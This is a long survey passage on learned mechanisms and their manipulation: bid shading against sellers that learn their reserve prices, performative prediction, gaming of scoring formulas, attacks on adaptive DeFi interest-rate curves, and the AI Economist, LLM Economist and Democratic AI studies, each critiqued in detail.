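Shading means bidding something other than one's true value. The thresholding formula requires the bidder to know how the seller sets reserve prices. In *Learning to bid in revenue-maximizing auctions*, Nedelec, El Karoui and Perchet (2019) also assumed a known reserve-price rule, but trained a neural network to find the shaded bids.

Their first attempts ran into sudden jumps because the seller's revenue curve could have two peaks of almost equal height, and a tiny change in the bids could make the seller switch between them. In one case, the switch raised the lowest value at which the bidder could win from 0.18 to 0.58 and cut the bidder's gain from 0.14 to 0.09. They had to smooth the bidder's objective before the network could learn reliably. Such near-ties are also a problem for an operator, because participants can fare very differently under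 two settings that bring in nearly identical revenue.

*Adversarial Learning in Revenue-Maximizing Auctions* (Nedelec, Baudet and colleagues, 2021) dropped the assumption that the bidder knows the seller's method. In its simulations, the seller trained a neural network on past bids to decide who wins and what they pay. One strategic bidder tried several shading rules, let the seller retrain on the resulting bids, and moved towards the rules that had earned it more. All the other bidders bid their true values.

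| Auction, values uniform on 0 to 1 | Gain if truthful | Gain with learned shading | Change in seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item, two bidders | 0.083 | 0.181 | −12% |
| One item, four bidders | 0.040 | 0.069 | −4% |
| Two items, two bidders | 0.149 | 0.306 | −21% |
| Two items, three bidders | 0.096 | 0.148 | −5% |

The bidder learned a version of thresholding in the one-item auctions, but in the two-item auctions it learned only what fraction of its value to bid, so better strategies may exist there. The paper's introduction reports a 54% gain for two bidders and two items, but its detailed results give 54% for three bidders and about twice that for two bidders. With exponentially distributed values, the gains in the two-item auctions were only 13% and 18%.

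With one item and two bidders, the strategic bidder gained more than the 0.168 it would have gained in an auction with no reserve. This happened because the tuner still set a high reserve for the truthful rival, which often shut that rival out.

These figures show what one bidder could gain from a seller that assumes bids are truthful, when values follow textbook distributions. They probably overstate what a bidder could gain on a real exchange, where it would have to pay for every bad experiment and wait for the seller to retrain. Rivals might also start shading their bids.

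### What sellers can do, and what it costs them

The cleanest defence is to set each bidder's reserve price using only other bidders' data, so that no one's bids affect their own future price. This works well when the bidders are alike. Suppose instead that the seller makes separate offers to a small advertiser, whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a large one, whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 2. The best reserves are 0.5 and 1, which together earn an average of 0.75 a round.

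If the seller computes each reserve from the other advertiser's bids, the large advertiser faces a reserve of 0.5 and brings in 0.375. The small one faces a reserve of 1 and buys nothing, so total revenue is halved. All of the Nedelec papers raise this objection in some form. A seller most needs a good reserve when one buyer is dominant, because competition then does little to hold up the price, but the seller has no similar bidders from which to learn that reserve.

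A seller can also update slowly, which makes the buyer wait longer for its reward. In the one-buyer case, slower updates deter a buyer from mild shading less readily than from halving its bids. A buyer who bids 90% of its value loses only about 0.0015 a round under the old reserve, because the few purchases it misses were barely worth making, and gains 0.025 a round after the update. This shading is worthwhile even for a buyer who values each batch at only 6% of the one before. Slow updating also leaves the seller with an outdated reserve for longer whenever demand really changes.

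Some learning algorithms provably lead strategic buyers to bid almost truthfully, but the proofs assume that buyers care less about the future than the seller does. Nedelec, Baudet and colleagues cite an earlier result showing that, against a fully patient buyer, the seller's loss can grow in proportion to the number of auctions. The average loss per auction then never falls to zero, however much data the seller collects.

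Other algorithms are designed for bidders that are themselves programs. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) studies two bidding programs whose values stay the same from round to round. In a second-price auction, the program with the higher value soon wins nearly every time. The other program then gets too little feedback to learn that it should bid its full value, and its low bids reduce the price the winner pays.

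Their remedy is to start with an auction that sometimes gives the item to the lower bidder at random, which teaches that program to bid truthfully, and then switch to a second-price auction. The seller must fix the date of the switch before the first bid, because otherwise bidders could try to influence it. The revenue shortfall, compared with a second-price auction in which everyone bids truthfully, grows roughly as √T over T rounds. With the best single auction used throughout, it grows roughly as T^(3/4). Over a million rounds, that is about 1,000 compared with 32,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

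The drawback is that items go to the wrong bidder early on. The seller also stops learning from the bids, which is close to using a fixed rule.

### Retraining towards the worst forecast

Performative prediction covers any model whose use changes its own data, whether or not anyone means to manipulate the data. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that arise while it is in use, and the performative optimum is the model with the lowest such risk. A model is stable if no alternative would have a lower average loss on the data the stable model has produced, even if an alternative would have a lower performative risk.

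The published risk score from the introduction shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose now that depositors respond to the score only partly, and the probability that a depositor leaves is

p = 0.1 + 0.8 × score

The operator measures the score's squared error, counting a depositor who leaves as 1 and one who stays as 0. Each round, it replaces the score with the share of depositors who left.

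| Stage | Published score | Share who leave | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 26% | 0.196 |
| After one retraining | 26% | 30.8% | 0.215 |
| After two | 30.8% | 34.6% | 0.228 |
| In the long run | 50% | 50% | 0.250 |

At the first retraining, the operator's data suggest that raising the score from 20% to 26% will cut the error from 0.196 to 0.192. The higher score then drives away more depositors, and the error rises to 0.215. Retraining eventually settles at 50%, which is the only stable score and the one with the largest error. Publishing a score of zero would have given an error of 0.10 and kept 90% of depositors.

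*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that this can happen even when the loss functions are well behaved. In its example, retraining stops converging when people's response reaches a certain strength, and the stable point becomes the worst one when the response exceeds half that strength. In the deposit example, the stable point becomes the worst one above 0.5, retraining stops converging at 1, and the response is 0.8. If the response were 0.3, retraining would settle at a score of about 14%, with an error of 0.122. That is close to the lowest possible error, 0.10 at a score of zero, as Perdomo and colleagues' result for weak responses would suggest.

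The operator wouldn't see the problem in the training record. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), people in practice stop retraining when the updates become smaller than a chosen threshold. Here each update is 80% of the size of the last, so the record would look like steady progress towards a good model.

Minimising performative risk directly would not be safe either. A score of 100% also has an error of 0.10, but it drives away 90% of depositors. To distinguish the two scores, the operator would have to include the effect on depositors in the objective.

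This framework treats people as reacting to whichever model is in use. But the buyer who halves its bids is reacting to the retraining process, and would have no reason to halve them if the current reserve were permanent. Predicting that buyer's bids requires knowing both the current reserve and how the seller will choose the next one.

### When everyone games the same formula

In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023), Hennessy and Charles Goodhart, who formulated the law almost fifty years earlier, consider a statistician who fits a linear formula to honest records and then publishes it. Later applicants want a high predicted score and can inflate their data at a known cost.

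Suppose the formula adds 2 points for each unit of some input, and inflating the input by *a* units costs 2*a*². Each applicant maximises 2*a* − 2*a*² and so chooses *a* = 0.5, which raises the score by 1 at a cost of 0.5. With several inputs and equal quadratic costs, the resulting bias in the score is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. Ridge regression, a common technique that limits this sum to avoid overfitting, therefore also reduces the damage from gaming.

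The statistician can remove the bias by subtracting 1 from every score, but everyone keeps inflating their data, because an applicant who stopped would save 0.5 and lose a full point. The inflation is pure waste, but a statistician who cares only about accuracy ignores that and chooses larger coefficients than would be best for everybody.

If the cost depends on the percentage by which people inflate their data, people with larger true values inflate by more, and the statistician has to lower the slope instead, from 2 to about 1.46 with comparable numbers. In general, the statistician works out how people would game each candidate formula, adds that gaming to the honest records, and chooses the formula that then predicts best. Hennessy and Goodhart note that Björkegren and colleagues have tried a related method on real people.

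The correction depends on knowing the cost of gaming. If that cost were really 4a², applicants would inflate by only 0.25 and gain half a point, so subtracting a full point would leave every score half a point too low. When people's costs differ, no single adjustment is right for everyone. The method also needs honest records to start from, and in repeated auctions the strategic bidder may already have distorted the available records.

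### Attacking an interest rate that adapts

A lending pool's tuner learns from deposits and loans, so anyone with enough money can change its data. *A theory of Lending Protocols in DeFi* (2025) uses the term "utilisation attack" for doing this to profit from the change in interest. An ordinary interest curve limits the opportunity, because the rate goes back down as soon as utilisation does. Some protocols have proposed or adopted self-adjusting curves, and on those the effect on the rate can continue after the manipulation ends.

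Chitra, Erins and Kulkarni (2023), in *Attacks on Dynamic DeFi Interest Rate Curves*, analysed a rule of this form:

- Borrow rate = k × U
- New k = old k + α × (U − U*)

U is utilisation, U* is its target, and α sets how fast the rule adapts. k rises while utilisation is above target and stays where it is, however high, when utilisation is exactly on target. In their attack, someone borrows heavily to push up utilisation and k, then repays gradually while adding and withdrawing deposits to hold utilisation at the target. The attacker collects deposit interest at the inflated rate for as long as this continues.

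A simpler version shows why a large lender would be tempted. A pool has $100 million in deposits, $60 million of them from one lender, and other people have borrowed $50 million. The target is 50%, k is 0.08, α is 0.08, and depositors receive 90% of the interest. Borrowers pay 4%, and the large lender earns $1.08 million a year.

The lender now borrows the remaining $50 million for one period, using other tokens as collateral. Utilisation jumps to 100% and k rises to 0.12. When the lender repays, utilisation returns to its target, but k stays at 0.12. Borrowers now pay 6%, and the lender's income rises to $1.62 million a year. During the spike, interest on its own loan reduced the lender's earnings to a rate of $0.48 million a year, $0.60 million less than usual. Two periods at the new rate more than make up for that shortfall, and the extra income after that is profit, apart from transaction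 fees.

The profit lasts only while other users don't react. If borrowers repay or new depositors arrive, utilisation falls below target and k comes down. Chitra and colleagues argue that many users of these pools pay no attention to rates, so the worst case is often realistic. The attack also requires enough existing borrowing to earn interest from, and a protocol that passes enough of that interest on to depositors. By Chitra and colleagues' formula, the share passed on must exceed one third if existing borrowing is at its target level, and 60% if it is at half that level. The attack is never profitable if there is no existing borrowing.

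Those thresholds are doubtful. The paper assumes an attacker with no existing deposits, but its formula for the attacker's revenue includes interest on all the deposits in the pool. If it included only interest on the deposits the attacker adds, that interest would never exceed the interest on the attacker's own loan, and a newcomer could not profit this way. The danger comes from lenders who already own a large part of the pool. The paper says that existing deposits make the attack more profitable, but it works out only the newcomer's case and reports no actual attack.

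Its suggested defences include averaging utilisation over many blocks, making depositors stay for a minimum time, and limiting new deposits after a sudden rise in the rate. Each also inconveniences honest users or leaves money idle. A simpler defence is to limit k, and Mars Protocol, which had deployed a controller of this type, kept k within a fixed range. If the limit in the example were 0.09, the lender could raise the borrow rate from 4% to no more than 4.5%.

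A controller that estimates supply and demand from past behaviour raises the same problem in a different form. *AgileRate* (Bastankhah, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2024) compares such a controller with an ordinary bent curve. A lender can manipulate the ordinary curve too, by holding back deposits to raise utilisation and therefore the rate, but the effect is limited even if nobody else reacts. For a lender with 10% of the deposits in a pool at its 80% kink, the paper's formula gives a maximum rate increase of 8.9 percentage points when slope2 is 20%, and 3.6 points when it is 8%.

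With the learned controller, the limit depends on how strongly the other borrowers respond to the rate. Suppose a pool has $100 million in deposits and the same 80% target, and the other lenders ignore the rate. If each extra point on the rate reduces borrowing by $2 million, a lender with 10% of the deposits can shift the rate by at most 2.1 points. If each point reduces borrowing by only $200,000, the limit is 21 points, and as the response shrinks towards zero, the limit grows without bound. This is because the controller searches for the rate that would bring utilisation back to target, which can be very far from the current rate when borrowers barely respond.

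If every user is tiny compared with the pool, no one can move the rate alone and honest behaviour is best. For pools with large users, Bastankhah and colleagues propose giving less weight to data that look implausible in light of earlier estimates. In their simulations, a borrower who persistently exaggerated how strongly demand responds to the rate caused a deviation of up to 3.13 relative to the ideal rate with the plain estimator, but less than 0.5 with the modified one. A genuine rush to withdraw would also look implausible at first, so the same filter might delay the rise in rates meant to stop the pool from emptying.

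## Simulation studies: learned taxes and lending parameters

The models so far gave participants only one or two decisions, to keep the algebra manageable. Simulated participants can trade, compete for space, or put off work until a better year, and they can learn by trial and error while the tuner is also learning. But the results apply directly only to the simulated world. How well they apply outside it depends on whether the simulated participants can respond to a new rule, whether they can exploit it, and whether the researchers evaluated the tuner in the same model they used to train it.

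### An economy of wood, stone and houses

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) built a small economy on a grid and trained a neural network, the planner, to set its income tax. Four or ten workers move around the grid, collect wood and stone, and trade them for coins. A worker can use one unit of wood and one of stone to build a house, which earns between 10 and 30 coins depending on the worker's skill. Every action requires some labour. Workers learn to maximise their satisfaction from coins minus their total labour, and each extra coin adds less satisfaction than the one before.

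Each run has ten tax years. At the start of a year, the planner chooses a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, in steps of five percentage points. At the end of the year, the tax revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. The planner can see incomes, possessions and market prices, but not how skilled anyone is or how hard they worked.

The workers learned to specialise without being programmed to. The least skilled gathered wood and stone and sold them to the most skilled, who built the houses.

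Training workers and planner together is unstable, because each keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. Unskilled beginners who face high taxes may learn to do nothing, and a planner that learns from idle workers gets a false picture of what taxes do. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained them in stages:

- Workers practised without taxes for 50 million steps, while the cost of labour rose gradually to its full level.
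- Taxes then came in under a ceiling that also rose gradually. The planner had to set nearly random rates at first, so that workers learned to respond to many different schedules.
- The planner began to optimise after roughly 30 million steps, and training with taxes ran for a billion steps in total.

When the researchers let the planner start optimising too early, it failed to improve.

Zheng and colleagues say their framework avoids the Lucas critique because the simulated workers adapt to each new policy. This is true inside the simulation, but the researchers chose the labour costs, the spread of skills and the workers' taste for money, and adjusted them until simulated incomes under US federal taxes roughly matched American incomes in 2018. Different settings could produce the same incomes but different reactions to a tax change, so the match doesn't show that real people would respond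 as these workers do.

### What equality times productivity leaves out

The planner's main objective was the product of equality and productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality comes from the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality:

equality = 1 − Gini × N ÷ (N − 1)

With N workers, equality is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything. Multiplying the two measures out for four workers, with holdings after tax from x1 (poorest) to x4 (richest), gives

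score = 2x1 + (4/3)x2 + (2/3)x3 + 0 × x4

The richest worker's coins therefore add nothing to the score. If the four workers have 100, 300, 600 and 2,000 coins, the score is 1,000, and it would still be 1,000 if the richest had 5,000. The richest worker can raise the score only by paying taxes and buying wood and stone. With more workers, the weights still fall in equal steps from 2 to 0.

The score also leaves out effort. If a new schedule led everyone to work 20% more for 1% more coins, the score would rise by 1%, even if every worker was worse off. Workers can limit this harm by refusing work that isn't worth the effort, but the planner's score doesn't penalize it. The score also doesn't reward rates that stay predictable from year to year or a schedule that taxpayers can understand.

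Zheng and colleagues also trained planners on a second objective, an average of workers' satisfaction that gives more weight to those with lower incomes. Unlike the first objective, it takes labour into account.

### How large the gain is

The strongest alternative in the simpler settings was the Saez formula, which sets the marginal tax rate at each income level:

rate = (1 − G) ÷ (1 − G + a × e)

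*G* is the average weight that society puts on people earning more than that income, *a* depends on the shape of the income distribution, and the elasticity, *e*, measures how strongly people's earnings respond to the share they keep. In a one-step economy with 100 workers, where the formula is known to be optimal, the trained planner's rates nearly matched the formula's, which is a useful check that the training method works.

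In the grid economy, the planner scored more than 12% higher than the formula on equality times productivity with four workers, and 8.6% higher with ten. On the objective that counts labour, the gains were more than 8% and 2%, respectively.

These gains are over a strong version of the formula. A conventional regression on simulated incomes put the elasticity at about 0.87, but Zheng and colleagues tried a range of values and found that the formula did best at about 3. If 1 − G is 0.6 and *a* is 1, the formula gives a tax rate of 41% with an elasticity of 0.87 and 17% with an elasticity of 3.

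They attribute much of the gap to trade. When the tax on high incomes rose, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone. Prices fell, and so did the incomes of the gatherers, who earned far too little to pay the higher rate. The formula treats each person's response separately, so it leaves out this effect. Anyone who fits a formula to records of one market could make the same mistake.

An earlier preprint with the same title, by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), reported a larger gain of 16% over the formula. In that version, the researchers estimated the elasticity by regression, so a weaker baseline may explain part of the gain, though other details of the setup also differed.

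The 2022 scores are averages over the last 3,000 episodes of training, so they come from the same economy and workers that the planner was trained on. To check that the result wasn't due to chance, Zheng and colleagues repeated the training with five or ten random starting points on each of six combinations of map and population. The planner had the highest average score in all six, and all but one of its leads were statistically significant.

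Tax schedules also varied much less between repeated runs in the same setting than between different settings. The researchers take this as a sign that the method adapts well. But it also means that a schedule learned on one map is unlikely to be best for another, and any real economy differs far more from the grid than the maps differ from each other.

### Workers who learned to time their income

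The simulated high earners learned to pay less tax by earning a lot in some years and little in others, so that more of their income fell into brackets with low rates. Suppose the tax is 60% on the first 100 coins earned in a year and 20% on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 120 in tax, while one who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 80.

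This only helps if some higher bracket has a lower rate than the one below it. The learned schedule met that condition: on average, it taxed incomes between 39 and 160 coins most heavily and those between 160 and 510 lightly. Zheng and colleagues saw no such timing under the US federal schedule, whose rates only rise with income. The planner had therefore created an opportunity for tax avoidance that the federal schedule did not offer.

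They reply that the planner still outperformed the alternatives. It lost more revenue because workers timed their income more, but it collected the most overall, and its welfare scores already include the effect of the avoidance. This is better evidence than a test on passive taxpayers would have been.

Still, the workers had few ways to cheat. They couldn't hide income, move away or split earnings with a relative. They could perhaps influence next year's rates by changing this year's income, because past incomes were among the planner's inputs. But training rewarded each worker only for results within a single run of ten tax years. Unlike the patient bidder in a repeated auction, no worker had a reason to accept losses in one run to make the planner learn lower rates for later runs.

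### The learned tax with human players

The 2020 preprint, unlike the 2022 article, also tested a learned tax on people. Zheng and colleagues recruited players in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Groups of four played five-minute games under four tax systems in random order: no tax, US federal rates, the Saez formula and a learned schedule. Pay depended partly on performance and averaged $11.26 for about half an hour.

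The game was simpler than the one in the simulation. The researchers removed trading because they could not find an interface that people could use easily, and they made building the only action that required labour. They divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three because people produced less than the simulated workers. They used a fixed schedule from one of their better planners instead of a planner that revised the rates each year. The test therefore left out the learned planner's yearly adjustments and its effects on trade, both of which had set it apart in simulation.

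On equality times productivity, the learned schedule did significantly better than no tax and about as well as the US federal rates and the Saez formula, which it had beaten by 16% in simulation. On a welfare measure that gives more weight to poorer players, it did significantly better than all three.

The first result comes from a batch of 57 games and the second from a separate batch of 68. Zheng and colleagues dropped 14 of these 125 games because the players together earned fewer than 1,000 coins, which they took as a sign of lost connections or inactive players. But taxes can also reduce earnings, so this rule may have removed some games in which a tax did badly.

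The significance test for the first batch also treated players as independent, although the four people in a game share the same equality and productivity. This probably makes the advantage over no tax look more certain than it is. The test for the second batch avoided this problem by comparing whole groups, but there were only about 17 of them.

Unlike the trained workers, human players also built houses to block others from reaching wood and stone, and some trapped rivals in corners. Zheng and colleagues suggest that players did this partly because they couldn't trade, since a player who can't sell has less reason to leave resources to others. The learned schedule performed reasonably well despite this behaviour, which counts in its favour. But a game among four strangers playing for a few dollars is very different from a real tax system, and the researchers did not endorse the schedule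 for real use.

### Workers played by language models

Simulated workers trained by reinforcement learning need millions of practice steps before they respond sensibly to a tax, while a language model can read a tax schedule and respond immediately. Karten and colleagues therefore used language models as both the workers and the planner in *LLM Economist*. Each worker is a description of a person, and a language model decides how much that person works. The descriptions are drawn to match US census statistics on income and demographics. The planner starts from the US federal tax brackets and proposes new rates, learning from a record of earlier attempts in its prompt without retraining.

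With up to 100 workers, the planner found schedules that gave higher total welfare than the Saez formula. Letting the simulated workers vote periodically on who should be the planner raised welfare further.

The simulated workers can respond to tax rates they have never faced, which is an advantage over a formula fitted to past data. But the model that produces their answers was trained on a lot of writing about taxes, including what economists say people do when taxes rise. If a simulated nurse cuts her hours after a tax increase, the model may be repeating a textbook, so a result that matches economic theory is weak evidence about how real nurses behave.

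The score also has a familiar weakness, because the gain was measured in the same artificial population in which the planner found its rates. A natural next test would compare the simulated workers' choices with those of real people after a tax reform, preferably one that happened after the model's training data ended.

### Collateral limits in a scripted market

Two studies applied reinforcement learning to lending pools modelled on Aave. *Auto.gov* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) trained a program to set the collateral factor, the share of a deposit's value that its owner may borrow against. *From Rules to Rewards* (Qu, Gogol and colleagues, 2025) trained one to set interest rates.

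| | Collateral study | Interest-rate study |
|---|---|---|
| What the program sees | Ten inputs for each of three pools | 21 daily indicators of liquidity, debt, rates and risk |
| What it can do | Raise, lower or keep each pool's collateral factor | Change the deposit rate and the borrow rate |
| Reward | Change in the protocol's net worth | Utilisation near target, cheap loans, good returns for depositors, stable rates |
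| Data | Simulated prices and a simulated user | Aave's records for two tokens, March 2021 to February 2025 |
| Baseline | Collateral factor fixed at 0.8 | The rates that Aave charged |

In the collateral study, one simulated user represents the whole market and follows fixed rules. The user deposits more when the protocol's terms are better than those elsewhere, and borrows more when loans are cheaper. Blocked withdrawals, liquidations and changes to the collateral factor make the user more cautious.

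This user responds to a new rule only as the script says. After training, the program changed the collateral factor less often. Xu and colleagues call this the correct lesson, because changes made the user cautious and reduced the protocol's income. But they had written that reaction into the script, so the result shows that the program learned the script, not that real depositors prefer stable settings.

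Xu and colleagues also simulated attacks. At random moments, the user inflates one token's price to 200 times its real value, posts that token as collateral, borrows the other two and doesn't repay. The program chose lower collateral factors when attacks were possible, and the researchers concluded that it had learned to balance safety against profit.

But a somewhat lower factor would do little against this attack. If the attacker posts 10,000 tokens that are really worth 1 each but now appear to be worth 2 million in total, a factor of 0.8 allows a loan of 1.6 million, and a factor of 0.1 still allows 200,000. The other two pools start with deposits worth only 15,000 each, so the attacker can empty both either way. If the program did better than the baseline under attack, a moderately lower limit was probably not the reason.

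One possible reason is the choice of runs. To show what a well-trained program does, Xu and colleagues picked the first late run whose score was in the top quarter of those with a positive score, while for the untrained program they picked a run with the median score. Requiring a positive score excludes late runs in which the protocol lost money overall, which are the runs that matter most for safety.

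The baseline was also easy to beat. It gave a volatile token the same factor of 0.8 as a stable one, but in the researchers' data, Aave tends to set lower factors for volatile tokens.

Each run had new prices and attack times, which makes it less likely that the program simply memorised one history. The baseline faced the same prices and attack times. But the attacker always used the same method and never timed its attacks according to the program's settings. A real attacker could wait until the program had raised the collateral factor of a thinly traded token. Xu and colleagues suggest adding several users, basing their behaviour on historical records, and letting them learn for themselves. Letting users learn would come closest to a real test.

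### Interest rates that nobody charged

Qu and colleagues trained their program on Aave's daily records for WETH and WBTC, a token version of bitcoin, rather than on an invented market. This is called offline reinforcement learning because the program learns from a fixed log without trying out rate changes itself. It estimates the long-run reward of each possible rate change and learns to choose the one with the highest estimate.

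Qu and colleagues compared three methods. One imitates the recorded rates, and another lowers the estimated reward of actions that the log doesn't contain. The third, called TD3-BC, is trained to increase reward, with a penalty for departing from the record. They preferred TD3-BC, mainly because its training was stable. Stable training means that the estimates stopped changing much, but they can settle at the wrong values.

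They report that the third method raised the typical deposit rate in the WETH pools and reacted faster than Aave's rules to three crises, including the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX in November 2022. But the study doesn't model how borrowers and depositors would have reacted to the different rates, so its results show the rates the program would have set but not how they would have affected the pools. The analysis of bad debt, for example, measures the size of changes in the borrow rate and doesn't count any bad debts.

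The records can't fill that gap, because Aave's interest curve sets the rate from utilisation. As long as the curve stays the same, every day with 96% utilisation has the same borrow rate. Suppose that rate is 12%, and utilisation usually falls by two points the next day. Perhaps borrowers repay because loans have become expensive. Or perhaps they would have repaid anyway, because whatever caused the rush had passed. Both explanations fit the record perfectly, but they make different predictions about other rates:

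| Borrow rate at 96% utilisation | Next-day fall if borrowers respond to the rate | Next-day fall if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 12% (recorded) | 2 points | 2 points |
| 6% (never charged) | 1 point | 2 points |
| 24% (never charged) | 4 points | 2 points |

More years of data under the same curve would only repeat the first row. A higher rate helps refill the pool if the first explanation is right, but only makes borrowers pay more if the second is. A learning program still assigns a reward to the rates in the other rows, but does so by extrapolating from its own assumptions.

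Aave's managers sometimes changed the curve, so the records include some days with similar utilisation and different rates. But they often did so because conditions had changed. After FTX collapsed, for instance, they adjusted the curves for some tokens while users were already pulling out their money. Comparing borrowing before and after such a change mixes the effect of the new rate with that of the crisis. The Lucas critique also applies, because past users faced a published curve, not a program that learned from them. The records also can't include attacks on the program, because it wasn't running at the time.

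Qu and colleagues' best protection against this problem is the penalty for straying from the record. It keeps the program close to rates that Aave charged, where its estimates are most reliable, but it also leaves less room to find better rates. Consistent with this, the learned rates were only 0.45% to 1.57% more variable than Aave's over the full period.

The study also highlights much larger increases in variability under stress, up to 84% for the deposit rate in one WBTC pool. But that rate had hardly moved to begin with, and its standard deviation rose only from about 0.005 to 0.01 percentage points. In the most turbulent period the study lists, February to October 2022, the variability of the WETH borrow rate rose by just 0.67%.

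Qu and colleagues also point out that the program reacted to the crises even though nobody had labelled them in the data, but it had trained on data from all three. It would be fairer to train the program on records up to some date and then test it on later crises. Even that would show only whether it raises rates at sensible times, not whether borrowers would repay as a result.

The program also sets the deposit rate and the borrow rate independently, although borrowers' interest has to pay for depositors' interest. If borrowers pay 3%, utilisation is 80% and the protocol keeps 10% of the interest, depositors can receive at most 3% × 0.8 × 0.9 = 2.16%. Rewarding the program for higher deposit rates and lower borrow rates encourages it to exceed this limit, and the published design includes no rule against doing so. Qu and colleagues list the lack of hard safety limits as a weakness. The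 automation Aave later deployed changed only the borrowing curve, so its deposit rates still followed from what borrowers paid.

Later papers can also overstate what earlier systems did. In their appendix, Qu and colleagues say that the earlier collateral program by Xu and colleagues cut bad debt by 50% to 60% and set borrow rates. Xu and colleagues reported no such figure, and their program changed only collateral factors.

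A protocol could collect the missing evidence by varying its rates independently of market conditions. For example, it could choose at random each week between two slightly different rate curves, then compare how much people borrowed and repaid at the same utilisation. Testing small differences would be fairly safe, but it would leave uncertain how people respond to a very high rate in a nearly empty pool, which is when the setting matters most.

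## Laboratory experiments: people playing under learned rules

In a laboratory experiment, researchers train a rule in simulation and then have real people play under it for money. They randomly assign the rules, or the order in which a group plays under them, so the rules cause any systematic differences in behaviour. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have run two large studies of this kind. As in the human test of the AI Economist, they finished training each rule before its test participants started to play.

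### An investment game with unequal endowments

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), groups of four strangers played a ten-round investment game online. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three all received the same amount, from 2 to 10 coins. Each player privately decided how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by a factor of 1.6, and a redistribution rule divided it among the players.

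The researchers compared their learned rule with three simple ones:

- Strict egalitarian: everyone gets an equal share of the fund.
- Libertarian: everyone gets back 1.6 times what they put in.
- Liberal egalitarian: shares are proportional to the fraction of their coins that players put in.

Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins, and the others each put in all 4 of theirs. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2.

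| Rule | Payout to the rich player | Payout to each other player |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Each simple rule has a weakness. With equal shares, a coin put into the fund returns only 0.4 coins to the person who gave it, and contributions fell over the ten rounds. The libertarian rule raised contributions but left the players very unequal. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players soon learned to contribute, but the rich player did not. If everyone in the example put in everything, each would get back 8.8 coins, so the rich player would do better to keep all 10.

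### A rule trained to win votes

The learned rule was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to win votes. Training took about 10 million games, far too many for people to play, so Koster and colleagues built substitutes. They used about 4,000 records from pilot games to train other networks to imitate how people contribute. They then added a formula for how these imitated players would vote between two rules, A and B:

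chance of voting for A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.4D))

D is a player's total payout from the fund under rule A minus their total payout under rule B, divided by the coins they receive per round. If rule A pays a player 4 coins more than rule B over the whole game, the chance that they vote for A is about 80% if they receive 4 coins a round, but 64% if they receive 10. An extra coin therefore usually wins more votes when it goes to a poorer player.

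The formula also ignores the coins that players keep. A rich player who puts in 10 coins and gets back 8.8 counts as better served than one who puts in nothing and keeps all 10. The formula had some support, because payouts relative to endowments were the strongest predictor of how people voted in the pilot games. But the tuner was maximising predicted votes over ten million games with no real voters.

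During training, the learned rule competed against the liberal egalitarian one, which had won a simulated tournament among many mixtures of the simple rules. The researchers then stopped training the network and tested it on new people.

### How people voted

Groups played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, in varying order, then voted on which to play under again for extra money. Each rule's chance of being used equalled its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their own preference.

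| Rival rule | Votes cast | Share for the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on "rational" players | 736 | 57% |
| Trained human referees | 244 | 62% |

The first three rows add up to 3,260 votes, but the paper reports 2,508 participants in that experiment. Its total for the first three experiments fits the vote counts much better.

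The learned rule's lead over its strongest rival, the liberal egalitarian rule, depended on how equally coins were distributed at the start. It won 64.5% of votes when everyone received the same number of coins, but only 47.4% under the greatest inequality, which was statistically no different from a tie. So where redistribution mattered most, ten million simulated games had produced a rule no more popular than one that can be stated in a single sentence.

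The two rules also worked similarly. The learned rule broadly rewarded players for the fraction of their coins they contributed, but returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. The human referees, 61 former players who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 per vote, responded less to contributions. They gave poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had.

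The rule trained on "rational" players shows how tuning a mechanism in simulation can fail. Koster and colleagues trained it like the other learned rule, except that its simulated players maximised their own earnings instead of imitating people. When endowments were unequal, it paid mainly the three poorer players, who hold most of the votes. Rich human players soon stopped contributing, which left the poorer players worse off too. When endowments were equal, people liked the two learned rules about equally. Both rules had the same voting objective, so the failure came from the model of how people would respond.

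### What a vote leaves out

Votes are a proxy for what is good for the group, but they do not measure how much each person gains or loses. A rule that gives three players 1 extra coin each and takes 10 coins from the fourth can win by three votes to one, even though it leaves the group 7 coins poorer.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could inherit democracy's "tyranny of the majority". They argue that the problem is less acute in their game because disadvantaged players outnumber advantaged ones, as in real income distributions. For other uses, they suggest adding protections for minorities to the training objective, much as laws protect minorities from elected majorities.

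That answer works for this game because the minority is rich. The rich player also has some power, since the others need those contributions and suffer when they stop. A poor minority, or one whose contributions nobody needs, would not have that protection. The suggested change to the objective might help, but someone would have to decide which minorities to protect and how much their losses should count, and the vote was supposed to settle those questions.

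Votes can also miss harm that builds up slowly. Players voted after ten rounds under each rule, and each player received the same number of coins every round, regardless of earlier rounds. No rule could use up anything later rounds needed, so the experiment could not show whether people would vote for a rule that did.

The game's design partly shaped the players' preferences. Players received their endowments at random, and people may feel differently about redistributing money that someone has earned. They learned each rule only by playing under it, and the researchers accept that an explanation might have changed the votes. Everyone also began with ten rounds of equal sharing, which might have made other rules look better. In a control experiment that added ten libertarian rounds after these, players still preferred the learned rule, so the starting point probably doesn't explain the result.

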